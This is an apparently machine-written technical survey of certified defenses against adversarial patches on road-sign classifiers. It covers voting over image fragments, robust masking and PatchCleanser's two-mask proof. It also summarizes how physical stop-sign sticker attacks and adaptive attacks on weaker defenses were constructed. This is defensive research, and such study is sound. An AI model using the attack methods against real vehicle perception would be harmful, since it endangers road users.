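# Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Patches on Road Signs and Driving Scenes

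## Sticker attacks and the idea of a certificate

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, often no bigger than a sticker, that makes an image-recognition model give a wrong answer when the pattern is in the camera's view. A patch on a stop sign can make software report a speed limit while a human driver sees a stop sign with some graffiti on it. A certified defense is a recognition method with a mathematical proof that, for particular images, no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position. Researchers turned to such proofs in 2019, after attackers had found easy ways around simpler defenses.

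### How a camera reads a sign

Sign-reading software works in two steps (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*). First, a detector searches the whole camera frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign. The software then cuts out the box, resizes it and passes it to a classifier, which scores every type of sign it can recognize and returns the type with the highest score. Both parts are now almost always neural networks, which learn from labeled photographs rather than following hand-written rules.

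The usual test for the second step is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of more than 50,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes. Some of the photographs are only 15 pixels across, and many classifiers work at 32 by 32 pixels, where a sticker covers a few dozen pixels. Pavlitska and colleagues note that attacks on signs are especially worrying because lidar, the laser sensor that helps many automated cars detect obstacles, cannot correct a misread sign.

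### The printable patch

Early attacks on neural networks changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. Such attacks are hard to carry out on a street, where the attacker cannot repaint the background and the camera may not register such faint changes. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead replaced one part of the image and did not limit how noticeable or strange the replacement could look.

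They found the pattern with gradient descent, repeatedly calculating which small change to each pixel of the patch would raise the model's score for the wrong label and then making those changes. Throughout, they pasted the patch into different photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations so that the finished pattern would not depend on any one scene. They then printed it on an ordinary color printer and laid it on a table beside a banana. The classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

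Brown and colleagues think the attack works because a classifier must give a single label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to label whatever stands out most. Their patch stands out more than any real object. It had some effect on a phone app whose model they had not used in the design, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

### The stop-sign experiments

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) developed a version of this attack for road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted stickers that would keep working as a car approached the sign and its distance and viewing angle changed. They photographed real signs from many positions and added artificial variation in brightness, cropping and shape. Then they searched for one pattern that pushed the classifier toward a chosen wrong label on average over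 all these views. If the sign appeared tilted in a photograph, they tilted the pattern to match.

The optimization had two more terms. One penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce. The other kept the changes small and used a mask to confine them to chosen areas of the sign. To choose those areas, the team first ran the optimization over the entire sign, favoring solutions that changed few pixels, and then put the stickers where the changes were concentrated.

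The laboratory test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees off center. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier labeled the clean sign correctly from the same position and assigned the attacker's chosen label to the stickered one. Graffiti-style stickers caused a classifier for American signs to label a stop sign "speed limit 45" from 10 of the 15 positions (66.67%), and a set of abstract black and white stickers did so from all 15. Against a second classifier, trained on GTSRB with American stop signs swapped in, abstract stickers produced "speed limit 80" from 12 positions (80%).

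For the road test, the team fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove toward it at up to 20 miles per hour. They checked every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second.

These high success rates came under conditions that favored the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and knew everything about them. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the first classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. Most importantly, the team cropped each sign by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random crops, the average rate for the chosen label fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time.

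*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, by Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), soon challenged the cropping. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos, and both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. They argued that a detector never places its boxes quite right, so the pattern's position in the box varies slightly each time, and that cropping tightly by hand removes variation that might spoil the attack. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Lu's group later fooled Faster R-CNN with large, obvious changes to the sign, and that the sticker team extended its method to YOLO.

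Early experiments showed that stickers can defeat a classifier given a cropped image of a sign, and follow-up work showed that detectors are harder to fool but not immune. Later attacks include patches that run along a sign's edges, presented in *The Outline of Deception* (2025), and dirt-like patches that other teams have laid on the road surface to mislead lane detection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests on commercial cars, in which attacks succeeded every time in some cases but much less often than expected overall.

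### Defenses that cleaned the image first

The obvious defense against a conspicuous patch is to find and remove it before classifying the image. Two defenses from 2018 did this. *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) computed a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the classifier's answer. In a normal photograph these pixels are scattered, but a patch produces a dense clump, which the defense blacks out. Against targeted attacks covering 2% of the image, it restored the right answer about 95% of the time. It also blacked out important parts of unpatched images and misclassified 12% of those images.

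*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) instead relies on the sharp color changes between neighboring pixels that patches tend to contain. It dims each pixel in proportion to how abruptly the image changes there.

Hayes already had doubts and tested the defense against an attacker who knew about it. When the attacker could scatter the same 2% of pixels over the whole image, the recovery rate fell from 98% to under 5%. But Hayes believed that an attacker confined to one small region could not defeat the defense.

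That turned out to be wrong. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked both defenses with small square patches placed only in the corners of the image. They first repeated the original kind of attack, which targeted the classifier alone, and roughly reproduced the good results. Then they targeted the classifier and the cleaning step together. Gradient descent depends on calculating how a small change to the patch alters the final score, which can't be done usefully through an all-or-nothing step such as blacking out a region. For Hayes's defense, Chiang and colleagues used a known trick. They ran the cleaning as normal, but calculated the next change to the patch as if the cleaning had left the image alone. For the smoothing defense, they calculated directly through the smoothing. The table shows the accuracy that remained on ImageNet, a large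 collection of everyday photographs.

| Defense | Attack designed with the defense in mind? | 42 × 42 pixel patch | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradients smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Hayes's saliency masking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Hayes's saliency masking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the patch to defeat it. Defenses should be designed with this attacker in mind, because anyone who can buy a car can study its software, and road safety should not depend on keeping the defense secret.

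Not every uncertified defense is as easy to defeat as these two. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defenses on pedestrian detectors. Adaptive attacks got past many of them, but one called PAD held up fairly well, though it took about 30 seconds per image. Zheng and colleagues attribute this resilience to a large, complex component that makes the attacker's optimization difficult. That component is an obstacle for current optimization methods, but better ones could overcome it, and the smoothing defense also looked solid until someone optimized an attack against it properly.

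### What a certificate promises

A proof has to begin by fixing what the attacker may do. That list is the threat model: how large the patch may be, what shape, how many patches, and where they may go. Most of the research assumes a single square patch of known maximum size, placed anywhere on the image, with any pattern at all, made by an attacker who has full knowledge of the defense. (Real attackers need not stick to one square, which later sections take up.)

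Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, one of the main certified defenses, write this down as a set. In slightly simplified notation, the images an attacker can make from a photograph x are

A(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z : r ∈ R, z ∈ X }

Here r is a stencil the size of the image, with 0 at every pixel inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. R contains one stencil for each allowed position. X is the set of all possible images, so z is any picture the attacker likes, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original photograph outside the patch and the second fills the patch with the attacker's pixels. If D is the defended model and y the correct label, then a certificate for x is a proof that

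D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

Read aloud: for every position the patch can take and every pattern it can carry, the output stays correct.

Certification is hard because it must cover every pattern an attacker could put on the patch. A 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image covers about 2.4% of the pixels and has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, which a computer can check one by one. But each of its 25 pixels has three color values with 256 levels each, so the patch can hold 256 to the power of 75 patterns, a number with 181 digits and far too many to test. A certified defense therefore needs an argument that holds no matter what the patch contains.

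Chiang and colleagues supplied the first certificate against patches. For each possible patch position, they let every pixel inside the patch range from fully dark to fully bright and kept the others fixed. They then calculated, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could reach. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no pattern in that position can make the network choose a wrong label. If this holds for all positions, the image is certified.

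The method never issues a false certificate, but it fails to certify some images that are safe, because the ranges widen as they pass through the layers. Networks that keep the ranges narrow classify less accurately. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Chiang and colleagues' best network for 5 by 5 pixel patches labeled 47.8% of unattacked images correctly, and the method certified 30.3% of images. They doubted that the method would scale to ImageNet.

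Those two percentages are the standard measures in this field. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and with a certificate. *MRCert* (2026) formally defines both as shares of the whole test set, so certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

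Suppose a tester designs a hundred patches against one photograph of a yield sign, and a defended sign-reading model returns "yield" every time. This shows that the model resisted those hundred patches, but another patch might still fool it.

If the photograph has a certificate, the model resists every attack on it within the threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee covers only that image, so a photograph of the same sign taken from a yard closer needs its own proof.

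Finally, the tester runs 1,000 ordinary photographs through the reader, which gets 960 right. This 96% accuracy doesn't measure how well the reader resists patches.

In practice, clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can differ widely. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to a normally trained classifier and tested it on 2,000 GTSRB images. The defended classifier classified 96.1% of the clean images correctly, and 74.6% when each image had an adversarial patch. It had certificates for 4.8% of the images (96).

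Accuracy under the attacks tried so far is an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible patches, since a better attack can only lower it. Saxena and colleagues designed their patches against the undefended classifier, so an attacker who adapts to the defense might well do better. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. On these 2,000 images, accuracy against the best possible patches therefore lies between 4.8% and 74.6%, and the experiment cannot narrow that range further. Some of the images without certificates may be safe in ways the method fails to prove.

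In pedestrian tests by Zheng and colleagues, PAD and another uncertified defense scored above 80% in average precision against one particular attack, while two certified defenses scored around 70%. Average precision is a combined measure of finding people and locating them correctly. The uncertified defenses were the better choice against that attack, but only the certified ones guarantee a minimum level of performance, and only on the images they can certify.

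The procedure Xiang and colleagues describe for certifying an image requires its correct label, which a car on the road does not have. They therefore treat certified accuracy as an estimate of how well a deployed system would withstand the strongest adaptive attacks, and do not claim to guarantee the answer for any individual image outside the test set.

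## Voting over image fragments

A patch can hold any pattern, but it covers only a small part of the image. If a defense classifies many fragments of the image separately and returns the most common answer, a small patch can corrupt only the fragments it overlaps. The proof then relies on counting those fragments rather than analyzing how the patch affects the computation inside a neural network. The first certificate used that analysis, which is harder, and had difficulty with larger images.

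### Tracing the patch through every layer

Chiang and colleagues traced the range of values that a patch could produce in each unit, a technique known as interval bound propagation. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between these limits:

upper = W(u + l)/2 + |W|(u − l)/2 + b

lower = W(u + l)/2 − |W|(u − l)/2 + b

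The first term is the output at the midpoint of the input range. The second uses the absolute values of the weights and gives the most the output could move from that value in either direction.

These limits are often too wide because the formulas ignore how units depend on one another. Suppose two units in one layer both copy the same patch pixel, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the formulas treat the two copies as independent and give a range from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues reduced them by training the network on its worst-case scores, which favors weights that keep the ranges narrow.

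The number of patch positions was a further obstacle, because each position needs its own pass through the network. A square patch n pixels wide has (N − n + 1)² positions on a square image N pixels wide. A 5 by 5 patch has 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, while a 42 by 42 patch has 66,564 on a 299 by 299 ImageNet image. This much computation is tolerable for certifying an image once, but training repeats it many times for every image. Training a small network on every position in CIFAR-10 images took about 46 hours of processor time, spread over four graphics processors, and Chiang and colleagues estimated that a larger one would take almost 15 days. They trained the larger network on only a few positions per image, chosen at random or with the help of a second network that predicted where the defense was weakest. They still checked every position when certifying.

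### One vote per fragment

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, replaced the ranges with a vote. Their method, derandomized smoothing, hides all of the image except one small block or band, then uses a neural network, called the base classifier, to label what remains. It repeats this with the visible part in every possible position. Each partly hidden copy is called an ablation. The label with the most votes across all ablations becomes the defended model's answer.

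Levine and Feizi developed the idea from their earlier defense against a stronger attacker, who can change a fixed number of pixels anywhere in the image. That defense gave the base classifier a small random set of pixels. Scattered pixels work poorly against a patch because each one is another chance to include part of it. For example, with a 3 by 3 patch on an 8 by 8 image, four random pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, whereas a 2 by 2 block overlaps the patch in only 25% of its positions. When they applied the scattered-pixel method to 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, it certified at most 13% of images.

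The experiments used two main shapes of fragment. A block is a square s pixels on a side, and a column is a vertical strip s pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. A fragment that runs off one edge continues at the opposite edge, so a block can start at any pixel and a column at any horizontal position. A 32 by 32 image therefore has 1,024 blocks or 32 columns.

The base classifier must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi gave each pixel six color channels instead of three, so that hidden pixels could have a code that no real color shares. They also trained the base classifier on ablated images to teach it to classify from strips and blocks.

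The base classifier can vote for several classes, or none, on each fragment. It scores every class and votes for each one that scores above a threshold, θ. If no class does, it abstains, so a strip of empty background adds nothing to the count instead of giving a vote to an arbitrary class. Voting for several classes may help when the right answer is often among the top few but not first. Abstaining raised certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches from 22% to 53% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which many strips are completely black. On CIFAR-10, where almost any strip of a photograph shows something, the gain was less than one percentage point.

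### The lead that a patch can erase

Write n_c(x) for the number of columns of image x that vote for class c. For a patch m pixels wide and columns s pixels wide, Levine and Feizi's theorem guarantees that the answer stays c if

n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 2(m + s − 1) + t for every other class c′.

The last term, t, accounts for ties, which the model breaks in favor of whichever class comes first in a fixed list. So t is 0 if c comes before c′ and 1 if it comes after.

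To see where the margin comes from, suppose the patch covers pixel columns i to i + m − 1. A strip that starts at column j covers columns j to j + s − 1, so it overlaps the patch when j is between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1, a range of m + s − 1 values. Every other strip contains the same pixels as before, so its vote stays the same. At worst, all the overlapping strips switch their votes from c to c′. Each switch takes a vote from c and gives one to c′, so the patch can narrow the lead by at most 2(m + s − 1).

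This holds for any pattern on the patch and any base classifier. For blocks, the same count applies horizontally and vertically, so a patch can affect (m + s − 1)² votes and the required lead is twice that.

In a sign image 32 pixels wide, with strips 4 pixels wide and one vote per strip, a patch 5 pixels wide overlaps 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. For example, a patch covering pixel columns 10 to 14 overlaps the strips that start at columns 7 through 14. The required lead is 16 votes, ties aside.

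| Votes for "stop" | Votes for "yield" | Lead | Worst possible count after an attack | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 18 | 17 to 15 | Yes |
| 24 | 8 | 16 | 16 to 16 | Only if "stop" comes first in the list |
| 23 | 9 | 14 | 15 to 17 | No |

Certification depends more on the winner's lead over the runner-up than on its total votes. If 22 strips vote "stop" and the other ten split 5, 3 and 2 among three other signs, the lead is 17. At worst, the count becomes 14 to 13, so the image is certified even though "stop" has fewer votes than in the failed case.

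No image can have a certificate once m + s − 1, the number of strips a patch overlaps, exceeds half the image's width. Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 32. A 13-pixel patch overlaps 16 strips and could force a 16 to 16 tie. Ties go to the class that comes first in the list, so only images of the first class could have a certificate. A 14-pixel patch overlaps 17 strips, which is more than half, so no image can have one.

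Only this last step uses the patch size, so the same trained model can provide certificates for several sizes. Levine and Feizi also found that the best strip width hardly depended on patch size. But someone still has to choose m, and a certificate for m = 5 pixels does not cover m = 6. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which presents a defense against several patches at once, criticizes this reliance on assumptions about size and placement, since damage to real images may be irregular or spread over several regions.

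### Why an exact count beats a sample

The word "derandomized" distinguishes the method from randomized smoothing, an older technique that estimates the vote from a random sample of altered images. Scattered pixels require sampling because there are too many combinations to label. In Levine and Feizi's best setting on MNIST, the base classifier received 45 of 784 pixels, which can be chosen in about 4 × 10⁷³ ways. An estimate from a sample can be wrong, so the resulting certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%. With 32 columns, the base classifier can label them all, so the vote count is exact and the certificate holds with certainty.

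Levine and Feizi also compared two ways of counting column votes on CIFAR-10. Estimating the leading class's share of the vote from 10,000 random draws certified 50.4% of images at the best strip width, while counting every column once certified 57.4%.

Part of the gap arises because a sampled estimate must allow for an unlucky sample. The sampled version also uses a stricter test. Bounding every class's vote share from a sample adds error, so the usual approach bounds only the leader's share and assumes that all remaining votes go to one rival. The leader then needs more than half the votes plus the exposed share. In the 32-strip example, this means more than 24 votes, so the split of 22, 5, 3 and 2 would fail.

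Levine and Feizi tested the defense by attacking it on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They designed the patches against a version of the model that averages the base classifier's scores, because yes-or-no votes provide no useful gradient for gradient descent. Accuracy under attack did not fall below the certified level, as the theorem guarantees.

### Networks with small receptive fields

Column voting runs the base classifier once for every strip, or hundreds of times for a large photograph. Other defenses get all their local votes from a single run of a convolutional network, in which each unit computes its value from a small neighborhood of units in the layer below. The part of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. In one dimension, a unit depends on five inputs after two layers with neighborhoods of three, but on only three inputs if one of those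 layers uses neighborhoods of one.

In standard networks the receptive field grows until it takes in nearly the whole image. In *PatchGuard*, a forerunner of PatchCleanser, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier whose last layer of local features has receptive fields 483 pixels wide, larger than the photographs. A patch covering 3% of an ImageNet photograph raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network's final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the attacked photographs. Xiang and colleagues also found that the patches produced a few extremely high local scores, which could outweigh all the others because the network takes a plain average.

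BagNet limits the receptive field by replacing many of the 3 by 3 convolutions in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 convolutions. Its versions have receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. If the patch is p pixels wide and the receptive fields are r pixels wide and d pixels apart, the patch can reach at most (p + r − 1)/d local scores along each dimension, rounded up. This is the count for columns divided by the spacing. For a 32-pixel patch and 17-pixel fields spaced 8 pixels apart, the limit is 6, so the patch can corrupt at most 36 of the 676 local scores that the network computes for a 224 by 224 photograph.

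Those 36 scores could still be very large. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2020) squeezes every local score into the range from −1 to 1. A patch that reaches k scores can therefore give a wrong class an advantage of at most 2k over the right one. The image is certified if the right class leads by more than 2k on the scores that the patch cannot reach.

Xiang and colleagues instead delete the suspicious scores, a step they call robust masking. For each class, PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero and slides a window across the grid of local scores. The window is as large as the biggest area a patch could corrupt. PatchGuard deletes the scores at the window position where their sum is highest, then adds up the rest. It predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

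The proof first bounds the evidence for a wrong class. Let t be the evidence for that class outside the area the patch can reach, and e the evidence the attacker adds inside it. PatchGuard deletes the window with the highest total evidence for the class, e*. The window covering the patch is one of the candidates, so e* is at least e. The remaining evidence, t + e − e*, is therefore at most t, however large e is.

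The attacker can weaken the right class most by wiping out all its evidence within the patch's reach. PatchGuard then deletes the strongest remaining window. Suppose "stop" has 100 units of evidence, the patch wipes out 15 and PatchGuard deletes another 15. "Stop" still wins if every other class has less than 70 units outside the patch's reach. PatchGuard certifies the image if the right class passes this test for every patch position.

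PatchGuard deletes a window for every class even when there is no patch. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point, since the evidence for the right class usually extends well beyond one window. If the defense instead deleted a window only when it held more than a share T of the evidence, an attacker could stay just under that limit. The most evidence that could remain for a wrong class would then rise from t to t/(1 − T). Against patches covering 2% of the image, setting T to 0.8 cut certified accuracy from 86.7% to 6.2%.

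Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, returned to plain voting. Their defense, BagCert, uses a network much like BagNet but turns each local score into 0 or 1 and adds up the votes. They train it directly for large vote margins. The step from 0 to 1 gives no useful gradient, so they treat it as a smooth curve during training. Chiang and colleagues used a similar approximation to attack Hayes's defense.

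BagCert also makes better use of the votes. Levine and Feizi assume that every exposed vote is right and could turn wrong, but often some are wrong already, and the attacker gains nothing from those. For each patch position, Metzen and Yatsura set aside the exposed votes and check whether the right class leads among the rest by more than the number set aside.

Applied to columns, this test can certify an image with the 23 to 9 count that failed earlier. If the eight exposed strips include two "yield" votes, the other 24 strips split 17 to 7 for "stop". Even if all eight exposed strips then vote "yield", "stop" wins by 17 to 15. The image is therefore certified if every run of eight neighboring strips contains at least two "yield" votes, which is possible when the nine "yield" votes are spread evenly. If some run of eight all vote "stop", the worst count is still 15 to 17 and the test fails.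 On CIFAR-10, the position-by-position test raised BagCert's certified accuracy by about three percentage points without changing the network or its clean accuracy.

### Transformers that skip the hidden part

Convolutional networks are not well suited to ablated images because they use most of their computation on hidden pixels, and information from the visible strip spreads only gradually through the layers. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, cuts the image into square tiles, turns each one into a list of numbers called a token, and adds information about the tile's position. In each layer, a process called self-attention updates every token using information from all the others.

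In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer as the base classifier for column voting. The transformer can work with any subset of tokens, so they dropped those that lie entirely in the hidden part of the image. With 16-pixel tiles, a photograph 224 pixels wide has 14 columns of 14 tokens. A 19-pixel strip overlaps two or three columns, leaving 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. The remaining tokens keep their position information, and accuracy barely changes.

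Only the base classifier is new, so the voting theorem stays the same. The gain comes from more accurate votes, which give the correct class a larger lead. On ImageNet strips, a small transformer was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than a ResNet-50 of similar size. Salman and colleagues also tried using only every tenth strip. This reduces the total number of votes and the number a patch can affect in roughly the same proportion, so the share of the vote needed for a certificate changes little.

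Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, went further with ECViT, a defense that processes several neighboring strips in one pass and lets each token draw information only from tokens in its own strip. With 37-pixel strips on a 224-pixel image, the number of passes falls from 224 to 37. The proof depends on this separation, because a patch in one strip could otherwise affect every vote in the same pass.

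Chen and colleagues also trained the transformer to infer what lies around a strip. In the first stage, it receives about 60% of a photograph and learns to reconstruct the whole. It then learns to reconstruct 60% from 30%, and finally a 30% band from a single strip. It predicts another trained network's summaries of the tiles, because exact pixels would be very hard to predict. At every stage it also learns to classify the image. The finished model still receives only one strip per vote, so a patch elsewhere cannot affect that vote.

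*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions* (2025) cites these two defenses and a third, ViP, as evidence that vision transformers give better certification results than convolutional networks.

### What a fragment leaves out

All these voting methods get their proofs by basing each vote on a small part of the image, which limits their accuracy. Wider fragments contain more of the object, but a patch also overlaps more of them. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results for 5 by 5 patches show this tradeoff.

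| Strip width (pixels) | Exposed votes out of 32 | Lead needed, ties aside | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 7 | 11 | 22 | 89.5% | 54.4% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

PatchGuard has the same trade-off. When Xiang and colleagues widened the receptive field from 17 to 33 pixels, clean accuracy on ImageNette rose slightly and certified accuracy against 2% patches fell slightly. The trade-off is weaker in some cases. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues gave 37-pixel strips to a transformer trained on 19-pixel strips. Its clean accuracy rose by nearly four percentage points, while certified accuracy against 2% patches stayed at about 38%.

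Levine and Feizi also tried basing each vote on several separate fragments. Voting on two columns at a time certified at most 39% of MNIST images, compared with 53% for single columns, because a pair is more likely to include part of the patch. Pairs of small blocks did almost as well as the best single block.

Salman and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer when the distinguishing detail sits in one small region, since many fragments will miss it. Road signs are often like this. For example, two photographs, each 32 pixels wide, might show a "30" and an "80" speed limit sign that are identical except for the first digit, which is 8 pixels wide. Only 11 of the 32 four-pixel strips overlap that digit. The other 21 are the same in both photographs, so they cast the same votes, and any lead they give "30" on one photograph counts against "80" on the other. Even if all 11 informative strips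 vote correctly both times, the two leads add up to at most 22. Levine and Feizi's certificate against a 5-pixel patch needs a lead of at least 16 on each photograph, or 32 in total, so at most one of the two can reach it. A better base classifier cannot change this. Metzen and Yatsura's test cannot change it either, because a patch on the digit can alter eight of the 11 informative strips.

Masking defenses such as PatchCleanser avoid the problem by hiding only a small area of the sign at a time and leaving the rest visible. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions*, these defenses now outperform voting at certifying a classifier's first-choice label.

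## Masking the image twice

PatchCleanser blacks out one square of the image, called a mask, and classifies the rest, then repeats this with the mask in other positions. If the mask is larger than the sticker and its positions overlap enough, one of them must hide the whole sticker, so the classifier will probably label that masked copy correctly.

But the defender doesn't know which copy hides the whole sticker. If only one of 36 masks does, at least part of the sticker shows in the other 35 copies, and a well-designed pattern might make the classifier read all of them as "speed limit 45". The attacker would then win a majority vote 35 to 1. Trusting a label that disagrees with the majority is no better, because the attacker may be able to cause several different wrong labels. *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Princeton CITP's plain-language account of the defense, gives an example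 in which the classifier labels masked copies of an attacked photograph "dog", "cat" and "fox", and the defender has to pick one.

Xiang and colleagues resolve this by adding a second mask. If the first mask already hides the sticker, the second hides only a little more of an ordinary photograph, and the label should stay the same wherever the second mask goes. If the sticker still shows, the second mask will hide it in one of its positions, and the label will probably change.

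### Three ways to reach an answer

Given a hypothetical photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it, PatchCleanser first classifies 36 copies, each with one mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label and stops, as usually happens when nobody has attacked the photograph.

Now suppose the classifier reads 34 of the 36 masked copies as "speed limit 45". The copy with mask A, which hides the whole sticker, gives "stop", and the copy with mask B, which hides most of it, gives "yield". PatchCleanser checks each label that differs from the majority. It keeps mask B in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. Some of these copies still give "yield", but the one with both A and B shows no sticker and gives "stop", so PatchCleanser discards "yield". It then keeps mask A in place and again adds each mask in turn. The sticker stays hidden in all of these copies and they all give "stop",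 so PatchCleanser returns "stop". In total, it classifies 105 different masked copies.

Suppose instead that the sticker is weaker and fools the classifier only when a mask also hides some of the letters, so that 33 copies give "stop" and three give "speed limit 45". Adding mask A to any of those three covers the sticker and changes the label to "stop", so PatchCleanser discards all three minority labels and returns the majority label, "stop".

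The algorithm therefore returns the agreed label, the label of a consistent dissenter, or the majority label. The attacker can influence which of these it returns, so the proof has to show that the label is correct in all three cases.

### Why the answer is right

The proof needs one condition on the masks and one on the classifier.

The masks must form a covering mask set, which means that for every allowed patch position, at least one mask hides the whole patch. In the notation used earlier, a patch position is a stencil r with 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere. A mask m is a stencil of the same kind, with 0 at every pixel it blacks out. The set M of masks is covering if

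for every r in R there is an m in M with m[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j).

Wherever r is 0, m must then be 0 too, so the mask blacks out the entire patch.

The classifier, F, must have two-mask correctness on the photograph x, whose true label is y:

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in M.

This condition applies only to the clean photograph. It includes the case where m₀ and m₁ are the same mask, so the classifier must also be right when any one mask is applied alone.

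Now let an attacker turn x into x′ with any patch the threat model allows, and let m* be a mask that hides this patch. The two photographs differ only inside the patch, and m* blacks out that area, so

x′ ⊙ m* = x ⊙ m*.

With m* applied, the attacked and clean photographs are identical. Every prediction that uses m*, alone or with another mask, is therefore the same as the prediction on the clean photograph with the same masks, and two-mask correctness guarantees that it is correct.

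If PatchCleanser exits by agreement, all the one-mask labels are the same. The label under m* is correct, so the others are too.

If the procedure returns a dissenter's label, that label stayed the same under every second mask. One of those masks was m*, and the label with m* in place is right, so the dissenter's label is right.

The remaining case is the majority exit. If the majority label were wrong, the label under m*, which is right, would be a dissenter. It would also stay the same under every second mask, because all those predictions involve m*. PatchCleanser would then have returned it before reaching the majority exit. The majority label must therefore be right.

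This argument holds whatever the patch looks like and however the classifier responds while the patch is visible, so the certificate covers attackers who know the defense completely.

The argument no longer holds if the classifier mislabels the clean image under even one pair of masks. Suppose it labels a clean stop sign "yield" under masks A and C together and "stop" under every other combination. An attacker places a sticker under A that causes every other one-mask copy to be labeled "speed limit 45". The copy with mask A is still labeled "stop", but adding C changes the label to "yield", so PatchCleanser discards the correct label and returns "speed limit 45". A real sticker pattern that can do this may not exist, but the certification procedure denies the certificate without checking for one.

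### How large the masks must be

Masks placed every few pixels would cover all patches but require far too many predictions. Masks placed further apart have to be larger, so that even a patch on the boundary between two masks is fully covered by one of them.

The required size follows from looking at one edge of the image. Let the patch be p pixels wide and the masks w pixels wide, with each mask starting s pixels after the last. This distance s is the stride. The first mask covers pixels 0 to w − 1. A patch that starts at pixel a ends at a + p − 1, so the first mask hides it as long as a is at most w − p. The first patch to escape starts at w − p + 1. The next mask must start there or earlier to catch it, so s ≤ w − p + 1. The smallest mask that satisfies this has

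mask size = patch size + stride − 1.

The stride depends on how many masks the defender has the compute to run. An image n pixels wide has n − p + 1 starting positions for the patch, and each mask covers the patch at s of them. With g masks along the edge, the stride is therefore (n − p + 1)/g, rounded up.

PatchCleanser uses six masks along each edge of the image by default. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch has 193 possible starting positions along an edge. Dividing 193 by 6 gives about 32.2, which rounds up to a stride of 33, and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The first five masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132. A sixth at 165 would run off the image, so PatchCleanser moves it back to 160. A patch that starts at pixel 70 ends at 101. The mask covering pixels 33 to 96 leaves the patch's last five pixels showing, but the next mask covers pixels 66 to 129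 and hides the whole patch.

The same calculation applies vertically, which gives a grid of 36 square masks. The masks overlap only slightly more than they need to, so for about 95% of patch positions, exactly one of them hides the whole patch. This makes the 35 to 1 vote a realistic worry.

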